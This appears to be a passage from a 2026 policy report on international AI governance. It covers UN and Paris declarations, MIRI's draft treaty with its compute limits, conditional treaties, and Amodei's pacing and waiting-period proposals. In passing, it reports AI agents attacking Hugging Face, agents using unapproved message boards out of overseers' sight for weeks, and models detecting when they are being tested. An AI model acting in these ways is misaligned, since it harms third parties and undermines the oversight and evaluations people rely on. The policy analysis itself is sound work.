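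The third request covers four of the six functions, if "enable verification" includes inspections and checks on national regulators. It is also very cautious, since the leaders named no threshold or date and asked members only to explore the idea, roughly what Glenn's panel had asked for sixteen months earlier. The first request depends on governments passing the laws discussed in the previous section, because companies cannot make a test mandatory for themselves. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, wrote that the leaders had urged binding measures, but the Call itself is not binding.

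### Trump's rejection and the Security Council

The next day, Trump told the General Assembly that the US "totally rejects" any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He said the US would watch AI through its Department of Justice and that he would not stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution". Hours earlier, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked the leading AI countries to share information on emerging risks and called for a multilateral framework to manage them. He compared the task to the Cold War, when rivals accepted that they had to manage an existential danger together.

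Trump rejected international control, but a week later he accepted some oversight by signing the White House accord, under which American companies are to hire outside auditors. He might accept an international body that compared the auditors' methods, but he would not accept one that could stop an American company from training a model.

France, which held the Security Council's presidency that month, convened a meeting on AI on 23 September. Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Council. France had also invited the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot, but no speaker from either appears in press accounts.

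The heads of the two leading American companies asked for more international cooperation than their government wants. Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) details their requests. Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and experts to share new threats. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted evaluation and verification systems for frontier AI. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one.

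The permanent members were further apart, judging by Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the same meeting:

- **France** wanted countries to write rules together under the UN and create a global mechanism.
- **The UK** said people would get the full benefits of AI only once regulation was in place.
- **China** called for solidarity and for giving development and security equal weight.
- **Russia** said countries should decide on controls nationally, and that any dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus.
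- **The US** said rapid progress was no reason to press pause.

All of these positions allow for a shared definition of an incident, but the American and Russian positions are hard to reconcile with international inspectors.

### The Paris declaration

On 9 November, a smaller group of governments signed a declaration with AI companies in Paris. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published a day earlier, lists six countries, ten companies and four civil-society groups, with a note that the list is still being updated.

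The wording also differs. The Dutch copy, unlike the Canadian one, lists verification among the areas that need "tangible and immediate results". It is unclear whether somebody added the word late or dropped it from the Canadian copy by mistake, but verification is the part of any agreement that governments find hardest to accept.

The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also promised to share information about serious incidents and to give whistleblowers confidential channels. The most useful promise may be the developers' commitment to build mechanisms that can shut down a model "including during training and internal use", which would cover prototypes like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

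Other promises are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with their existing practices, so a company could keep doing what it already does. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a permanent mechanism for cooperation would help. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

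Google, Meta and xAI signed Trump's accord in September, but neither they nor any Chinese company are on either list of Paris signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the accord and the Paris agreement, so their commitments to the two governments now overlap. Neither agreement includes a penalty for breaking those commitments.

The autumn's warnings are less independent than they look because Bengio, one of the most respected researchers in the field, was involved in several of them. He sat on Glenn's panel, co-chairs the UN's scientific panel and briefed the Security Council, and his nonprofit LawZero signed the Paris declaration.

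### Is the UN too slow to be useful?

Some people think a UN body would have too little power, while Trump objects that it would have too much. The first group has a strong case. General Assembly resolutions on AI do not bind member states, and the Security Council's permanent members can veto anything that would. The scientific panel published its first report in July 2026, nearly two years after the Global Digital Compact was adopted in September 2024. The next Global Dialogue will be in New York in May 2027, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). By then, the world will already be in the period when Amodei thinks a swarm could be capable of seizing the internet. Aguirre welcomed the leaders' calls in September but thought the situation too urgent to rely on them, so his four demands were for national measures.

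The UN's defenders reply that no other forum includes every country. Guterres made this argument to the Security Council on 24 November. In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he describes the Dialogue as giving every country a voice and the scientific panel as giving them all the same evidence. The nine Paris countries cannot claim to speak for the rest of the world, and a rogue AI agent could attack a hospital in a country that has no AI industry and no seat at other summits. Countries outside an agreement might also host companies that want to avoid it.

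However, the UN's inclusiveness helps make it slow, especially if governments insist on consensus, as Russia does. If each of 193 countries were 99% likely to accept a text, and they decided independently, the chance that all would accept it would be 0.99¹⁹³, or about 14%. For a group of 20, it would be about 82%. Real governments influence one another, so these numbers are only illustrative, but each additional country with a veto makes agreement harder.

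The value of wide membership depends on the institution's function. A register of incidents improves with every country that reports to it, and it can start before everyone has joined. Scientific assessment also benefits from wide membership, and the UN's panel has shown that it can publish within weeks. Inspection mainly requires the consent of the few countries where companies build frontier models. Adding a hundred others would make it more legitimate, but it would still fail without the US and China.

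In the Millennium Project's Delphi survey, fewer than half of the participants rated either of the UN agency models as highly effective, so even people interested in governing AGI have doubts about giving one agency all the work. This is a reason to divide it, with the UN handling evidence and incident reports while a smaller group that includes the United States and China negotiates inspections. The Dialogue in May 2027 will be an early test of the UN's role. Bengio, Altman and the Paris signatories all want countries to classify incidents the same way, which would require very little of governments. If UN members cannot agree on that, they are unlikely to agree on anything as intrusive as inspections.

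## How would a treaty to halt superintelligence work?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a treaty that would need inspectors from the start, and its researchers published a draft in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles under which the US and China would lead a coalition to stop general AI from becoming more capable. People could keep using the AI they already have.

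The authors think nearly every country would have to take part. If the US stopped alone, they estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the US and China stopped, somebody else would probably reach today's frontier in a couple of years.

### What the draft would ban

Article I forbids developing superintelligence, along with any work that brings it materially closer. Article IV turns this into limits on training compute:

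- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an older model further.
- A developer who wants to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must hand over the training code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
- Anyone may train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without asking.

The treaty's top limit on training compute is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that limit by mid-2025. The treaty would leave those models in use, because anyone can download the weights of many of them and no government could recall every copy.

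Before MIRI's draft, Andrea Miotti, who now runs the campaign group ControlAI, proposed the same ban above 10²⁴ FLOP in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). His treaty would start regulation at 10²¹ FLOP and require a review in Geneva at least once a year. Unlike MIRI's draft, it did not restrict research into better algorithms.

### A training run on each side of the limit

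The compute used in a training run is

FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the training achieves. Suppose a company has 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, and achieves 40% utilisation. The cluster then performs 1,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4, or 3.96 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so it performs 3.42 × 10²² FLOP a day.

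After 28 days the company has used 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is legal if the inspectors approved the run. Two days later it has used 1.03 × 10²⁴ FLOP and broken the treaty, though the model is hardly more dangerous. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they use compute as a stand-in.

| Training compute | What happens there | Time on the 1,000 chips |
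|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | Regulation starts in the 2023 treaty | 42 minutes |
| 10²² FLOP | Approval starts in MIRI's draft | 7 hours |
| 10²³ FLOP | MIRI's limit on further training of older models | 2.9 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban in both treaties | 29 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU presumes systemic risk | 293 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's law applies | 8 years |

Article V would require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep it in a facility that inspectors can visit. Each country would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them if necessary and register the type, number and location of the chips. It would then have to update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them for permitted work.

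The draft treaty's 16-chip threshold is chosen to fit its compute limits. With lower-precision arithmetic, which roughly doubles an H100's speed, and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small unregistered cluster could therefore do a modest training run unnoticed, but a banned run would take too long to be practical. Ten such clusters working together could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 73 days, so the draft also forbids linking them.

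Articles VI and VII extend the monitoring to chip factories and to the work that registered chips do.

### Why the limits would have to fall

Like any fixed compute threshold, these limits would weaken as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today could be matched in three years with about 4 × 10²² FLOP.

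| Years from now | Compute for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 244 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 days |

In a little over four years, anyone with 16 chips could train that model without telling an inspector. To keep the same level of ability out of reach, the limit would also have to fall by a factor of three each year.

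The draft treaty bases its limits on the algorithms of mid-2025. At the rate of algorithmic progress it cites, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP now allows a model that would have needed about four times as much compute in August 2025. That is roughly what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for R1, a model the draft was meant to rule out. A limit as strict as the original would now be about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

Governments couldn't keep lowering the limit forever, because ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to break it. The paper argues that monitoring those computers would probably be impossible and that trying would be wrong. This is its main reason for restricting research as well as hardware, but it gives two others. The first is that progress can come in jumps that leave no time to adjust. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute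 needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. The second is that researchers might find a way to build AI with few specialised chips, in which case counting chips would no longer help.

Article VIII covers research into ways to train more capable general AI, to train AI with much less compute or on scattered chips, and to design or manufacture better AI chips. An international office would sort this work into "controlled" research, which governments must monitor, and "prohibited" research, which nobody may do, fund, publish or teach. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it did not make AI more capable in general. Under Article IX, each country would need an agency to penalise violations, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers.

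Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and hope the ban can be narrow. That could be hard, because a better way to train a model of proteins might also work for a chatbot. They think a ban would be enforceable partly because few people have the necessary skills; the leading companies have about 5,000 researchers. That argument is weaker than it was in 2025 if AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, as Amodei says they do, because a secret project would then need fewer skilled people.

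### Who would decide?

MIRI's two draft treaties set the same compute limits but put different parties in charge. The US and China run the treaty in the paper's draft, while the draft on the If Anyone Builds It website sets up a new UN-style agency to run it.

| | Paper | Website version |
|---|---|---|
| Executive council | US and China at first | 15 seats: the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected countries |
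| Council decisions | Consensus | Mostly by majority |
| Training run that needs approval | Both countries' inspectors must agree | No reply within 30 days counts as approval |
| Surprise inspection | Council consensus | Council majority |
| Amendments | Council consensus | Any country can block one |

The paper's version is probably easier to start, since it needs a deal between two governments rather than fifteen or more. But it would also let those two rewrite every other country's obligations and, more seriously, let either one veto a surprise inspection of its own territory. The paper partly makes up for this by having each of the two gather its own intelligence on the other. Under the website version, a majority could order an inspection of an American or Chinese site over that government's objection. That makes it better as written, but much harder for either government to sign.

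### What would happen to violators?

Under Article XI, a government accused of breaking the treaty would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then demand closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

Article XII goes much further. If there is credible evidence that a country or company is trying to build superintelligence, any member may take "protective actions", including seizing chips, bombing a data centre and sabotage by hacking. Except in an emergency, these are meant as a last resort, after sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The article also applies to countries that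 never signed the treaty.

The draft is this harsh partly because it leaves existing chips intact, so a country that cheated could move quickly. At the speeds in the example above, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass the 10²⁴ limit in seven hours and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. Destroying the chips would give other countries years of warning, because a cheating country would first have to rebuild the factories. The draft rejects this option on the grounds that people would lose too much useful AI.

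A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but Article XV would first require it to give up or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It would still be subject to Article XII after leaving. As the proposal acknowledges, North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. It would be far harder to make the US or China surrender its chips.

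### How would the halt end?

The treaty has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could lift the restrictions once several conditions hold:

- Researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.
- Experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence.
- Governments can prevent people from misusing or stealing powerful AI.
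- A single, internationally monitored project is ready to proceed with care.

The paper says alignment research could take decades. It says a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Some researchers hope to shorten the work by having AI do it, but the paper argues that an AI able to solve alignment might itself be too dangerous to trust with the task.

The conditions do not specify how many years or how much agreement would be enough. In practice, the US and China would decide when to end the halt. Relaxing a limit takes consensus, so either country could keep the halt going after everyone else thought it was safe to stop.

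### The authors' own doubts

Scher and colleagues thought the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but warned that advances in AI could weaken it. They worried most about AI that can do much of the work of AI research. Controls on training do little about a dangerous model that already exists, so governments would also have to control what people use it for, which requires closer surveillance. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think existing models were clearly good enough at research to need this. A year later, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A treaty signed now would probably have to include some of the controls on use that Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid.

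The treaty's proponents say the political will for it does not exist. They therefore outline a gradual route, starting with a joint declaration by the US and China and a promise not to be the first to use AI to attack power grids, banks or hospitals. The two governments would then set up secure channels, tell each other about their most powerful systems every year and give notice of large training runs. Binding limits would come only after that. The proposal includes no dates for these steps, and each year spent on them makes the final treaty harder to enforce.

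### A treaty that waits for a warning

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, has proposed a treaty that governments could sign without stopping anything yet. In Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, it would work as follows:

1. Government AI safety institutes choose a compute threshold and revise it over time.
2. They test every model above it during training, with access to the model's inner workings.
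3. The developer has to convince them that the risk, including the risk of loss of control, is acceptable.
4. If they decide that it is not, the country must pause the model's development.

The Observatory's earlier essay, published in TIME in late 2024, described a broader halt, in which countries would stop all potentially unsafe training once AI came "too close to loss of control". Both versions of the treaty would have to include the US and China.

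This treaty would be much less of a burden than MIRI's if superintelligence turned out to be far away. But it depends on the institutes recognising the danger in time, and the Observatory admits that deciding how close is too close "will remain difficult". Scholefield and colleagues call evaluations an immature science. Rewording a test can change the result considerably, models can often detect that they are being tested, and nobody can list in advance every ability that might be dangerous.

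The institutes would have less time than it seems. If governments waited for the trigger before registering their chips, and registration took the 120 days MIRI allows, the length of tasks AI can complete would meanwhile grow by about half at the long-run rate and more than double at the recent one. Governments could avoid this delay by registering the chips in advance. They would still have to set the trigger well below the level they feared, because a breakthrough could raise a model's abilities sharply within one training run.

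The first real warnings have been ambiguous. In August 2026, about a week after OpenAI said it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability in one of its systems, Bilge cited a *Financial Times* report that the company had dismantled the team responsible for judging such thresholds. Public institutes would be independent of the companies, which is a good reason to have them make these judgments. But they would still have to decide what to do when a test neither shows a danger nor rules it out.

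The treaty's effect depends on that decision. If the institutes stop a model only when they can show it is dangerous, they may well act too late, but if they stop every model they can't show is safe, they might have to stop the leading models now. The TIME essay suggests a maximum risk of losing control of 0.002% a year, a standard it takes from nuclear reactors. A regulator would need about 150,000 years of operation without a failure (3 ÷ 0.00002) to show with 95% confidence, from experience alone, that the risk was that low. A developer would have to rely on a theoretical argument instead, and nobody yet has a convincing one. Applied strictly, the conditional treaty would have much the same effect as MIRI's halt.

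### The public case for prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Tens of thousands of people signed it. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The Statement sets out no limits, inspections or penalties, which made it much easier to sign than a treaty.

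Another signatory, the former British defence secretary Des Browne, makes the security case in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He points out that a nuclear weapon cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down. Physicists went ahead with the first atomic test only after calculating that it was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. Nobody has done a comparable calculation for superintelligence. Browne wants Britain to ban its development at home, then build support among other countries for a global ban.

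In June, Miotti (2026) argued in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that a ban is enforceable because so few companies can make advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. He thinks that within a few years superintelligence might need so few resources that monitoring becomes impossible. In September, he argued in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

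Miotti is also encouraged by nuclear arms control, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The comparison is less encouraging than he suggests, since India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built nuclear weapons despite the non-proliferation treaty. The world has survived those failures, but if Miotti is right about superintelligence, even one country building it might be fatal.

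Some politicians have begun to support a ban. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to prohibit superintelligence permanently, which goes further than the Statement. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he is the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. Others propose weaker measures. The AI Futures Project would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). In *We must pressure AI companies*, the Future of Life Institute's response to the Call for Control, Brakel (2026) asked for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement. However, the US government has told the Security Council that rapid progress is no reason to pause, and MIRI's treaty cannot take effect unless the United States signs it.

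### Lost benefits

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt lasting decades could delay cures and economic growth, but argue that people would keep today's AI and could still build specialised systems for medicine or self-driving cars. That would preserve some of the benefits, though nobody knows how many future discoveries would need more capable general AI.

A rough calculation shows that the disagreement over a halt depends largely on the estimated risk of human extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If better AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a 20-year halt would lead to 120 million preventable deaths. It would save the same number of lives, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by 1.5 percentage points. The treaty proposal assumes a risk of about 10%, and at that level a halt is easily justified. For someone who puts the whole risk at 1%, it isn't,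 unless they also count the future generations that extinction would prevent.

### Concentrated power

Governments that track chips and interview researchers could abuse those powers. The treaty's proponents accept this but argue that the present course is worse, because the first to build an obedient superintelligence might gain unrivalled power, with perhaps one to ten people in control. They would limit abuse through narrow legal powers, transparency and oversight by several countries.

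Their comparison is most persuasive to people who, unlike them, think an obedient superintelligence is likely. Because they expect the first one to obey nobody, their stronger reason for accepting the danger of surveillance is that they think the alternative is extinction. The promise of oversight by several countries fits the website version better than the paper, in which two governments hold nearly all the power.

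### Enforcement by force

The most serious objection to Article XII is that it could start the kind of war arms control is meant to prevent. A government might misread the evidence and bomb a harmless data centre, or use the treaty as an excuse to attack a rival. The council would review each attack, but since it decides by consensus, the US or China could block any finding against itself.

Scher and colleagues reply that countries already attack weapons programmes they fear, as Israel and the US did in Iran in June 2025, and that written rules would restrain those attacks and make the threat clearer. They are probably right that leaving force out of a treaty would not stop a frightened government from using it. But a threat to bomb data centres in the US or China would be much less believable because, unlike Iran, both have nuclear weapons. Most frontier AI development takes place in those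 two countries.

Miotti's treaty would rely on export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation to deter countries outside it. More governments might sign that version, and it could work against a small country that has to import its chips. It would do little to stop the US or China. So either treaty would last only as long as both governments feared superintelligence more than falling behind.

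## Would slowing development buy useful time?

A treaty to halt superintelligence would stop general AI from becoming more capable, while pacing would let it keep improving, but more slowly. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when companies develop AI above a chosen level of capability. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support work on the tools this would need. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

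Amodei hopes slowing down will gain a year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability. Published estimates suggest his own company's speed limit would gain between two weeks and just under three months. The longer limit he wants written into law would gain an estimated two to five months.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

*Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA* (Puel, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Amodei thought slowing AI down was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. By September he was calling for a slowdown. His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

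Neither reason resolves Amodei's January objection, since autocracies have as much incentive to continue as before. He has instead changed his view of how dangerous it would be not to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Amodei now thinks the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

Amodei doesn't want to halt training. He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. His September plan has three steps:

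1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an outside team ongoing, employee-like access. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps assess how the company trains its models, as well as the finished models. Bank supervisors already work this way.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
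3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The steps don't have to happen in order, but the first makes the other two easier to check. If companies agreed not to use new models for research until 60 days after training, an evaluator with access to internal records might be able to tell whether they were cheating, but someone who saw only their public products could not. The second step needs governments partly because competition law generally forbids rival companies from agreeing to limit what they produce.

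### The five principles

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out five principles for a US law. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) notes that the principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess alignment, monitoring and security risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally. It would have to disclose serious incidents.
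- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait before using a new model to improve later ones.
- **Pacing.** A company could not take a model past certain capability thresholds until safety and security had improved to match.

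The first two would have applied to the unreleased prototype that attacked Hugging Face. They also go further than the draft bill Anthropic circulated in October, which set a much higher threshold for government action. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies that comply to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

### How the speed limit would work

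Recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. For years, AI companies have used models to write code that filters data, or to make calculations run faster on their chips. In the most extreme form, each model would build its successor without human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks AI may soon be able to do this and that no company should let it.

He would prevent it with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. An agency could later make the wait much longer. If each model had to wait 60 days before helping to build the next, a chain of self-improving models could advance by at most six generations a year, compared with 26 under a 14-day wait.

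A law would also have to specify when the clock starts and which models it covers. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, had worked out one version about three weeks earlier:

1. The developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights.
2. The clock starts. The wait is ten days at first and might rise to 90.
3. Until it ends, the company may use the model only for safety testing, although it can continue to train it.
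4. The rule covers a family of models as soon as one version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait.
5. In an emergency, the auditor can let the company use one named version early, to deal with a specific incident.

This version is stricter than Amodei's, which would forbid only research that makes later models more capable. The fourth rule stops a company from avoiding the wait by improving its models in many small steps, because each improvement is measured from the last model that completed the wait.

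### How the pacing rule would work

A waiting period ends on a fixed date, but a capability threshold could delay a model indefinitely. Suppose the law sets the threshold at the ability to run a month-long research project unaided. A company whose next model is likely to pass that threshold would have to show better monitoring and better protection against theft before training or deploying the model, and would have to keep working on safety until it could.

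To decide when to slow development, officials need a measure of capability and a way to judge whether safety has kept up. Parekh reports that Amodei credits OpenAI with a new measure of capability based on perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Judging safety is much harder. METR could not confidently rule out misalignment based on Anthropic's own risk report in October, and officials would have to make similar judgments while a company waited to train its next model.

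Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks contested decisions of this kind are unavoidable given the current state of the science. He still wants the government to be able to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks in the public interest. But he does not think the thresholds are a good way to slow development now, and would rather limit the computing power that companies use for research.

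### How much time would these measures buy?

A 60-day wait delays progress by much less than 60 days, because researchers carry on with the previous model. Suppose a company's research runs at twice its unaided speed with the old model and 2.5 times with the new one. During the wait the company does the equivalent of 120 days of unaided research instead of 150. Once it can use the new model, it makes up the missing 30 in 12 days. In general, the delay from a wait of *w* days is

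*w* × (1 − old speed/new speed)

which here is 60 × (1 − 2/2.5), or 12 days. The delays add up, so ten generations of models would arrive 120 days late in total.

Gould and Bostock (2026) got a similar result in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using a far more detailed model built by the AI Futures Project. Lifland, who works there, published his own estimates.

| Measure | Estimate | Delay |
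|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in starting to train one model | Lifland | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | 2 months to full automation of AI research, 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
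| 15% cap on computing power for capability research | Larsen and Dean | About a year |

The estimates all come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they are not independent. They are also very uncertain. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, and he calls his assumptions for the longer wait generous, since they have the rule starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement.

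The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes a simpler calculation that doesn't use the model. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of AI models separate full self-improvement from loss of control, and that research stops completely during each 14-day wait. The waits would then add up to 84 days, still less than three months.

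The waiting periods are therefore much shorter than Amodei's own goal of a year or two, unless the agency extends them substantially. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested a lag of perhaps nine months.

The last row of the table comes from Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They point out that any plan that slows AI must reduce the resources that go into research or make companies use them less efficiently. Under their plan, a company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they make AI more capable, and publish the totals after an independent auditor checked them. Their example company uses 64% of its computing power to make AI more capable. It would have to cut that to 15% and could use the rest to serve customers or do safety research.

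The plan's weakness is that safety research is hard to separate from capability research. A better way to find errors in a model's reasoning, for example, might make the model both safer and more capable. Larsen and Dean would count such work as capability research, but they admit that there are many edge cases and that they have no precise definition.

### What have the companies done since?

Altman and Musk quickly backed the September essay, and Altman promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI. Berkowitz notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. Parekh says Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also supported the essay, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. The supporters gave up little by agreeing, but by early December some of the companies had gone further.

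| Measure | Company | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic | At work since October |
| Embedded evaluators | OpenAI | Agreements with four organisations |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic | Promised as an experiment |
| Later training of the next model | Anthropic | Postponed from November to January at the earliest |
| Pause in general releases | Anthropic | In force |

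The promise about evaluators has had the clearest results. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff members had employee-like access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports, whereas it could have vetoed METR's October review. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Evaluators don't slow a company's development by being there, but they can show whether it has slowed.

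Anthropic has already put off pretraining its next model, the first main stage of building it, by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by January. It has also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay to pretraining.

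*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the pause in general releases as a way to let safety measures keep up with development. Parekh says the pause will last until Anthropic's filters for misuse improve. It began only weeks after the company introduced Claude Fable 5.2, so it has not yet delayed releases much. It also does not slow research inside the company.

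OpenAI has had delays too, but mostly because things went wrong. In August it said it would slow development of Astra because of cybersecurity concerns. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, lists failed training runs, forced pauses and a release cancelled in September, which together delayed the company by weeks to months. By mid-November OpenAI had released another flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

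None of this yet shows that AI is improving more slowly. METR, which made the most relevant outside measurement, reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That finding came before the 14-day wait, so it is not evidence of whether the wait will work. The embedded evaluators could test this by comparing the company's research speed before and after the wait was introduced.

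### What is the time for?

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in 2025, distinguishes three abilities: developing more capable AI safely (safety progress), tracking and forecasting how dangerous each step would be (risk evaluation), and holding development back when safety requires it (capability restraint). Slowing development is a form of restraint, and it does little good unless people use the time to improve the other two abilities.

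Anthropic has used some of its time to make progress on safety. It moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. It also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. These steps are better evidence of progress than a delay alone, although the number of issues is a poor measure of how serious they were.

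Risk evaluation may need more than 14 days. annawang points out that short tests are more likely to miss problems that involve swarms, memory or long tasks. OpenAI's agents used unapproved message boards for weeks before the Hugging Face attack, so a two-week test could easily have missed this behaviour. More time would also help with problems outside AI companies, and the blog Noahpinion mentions better security around biology laboratories as an example.

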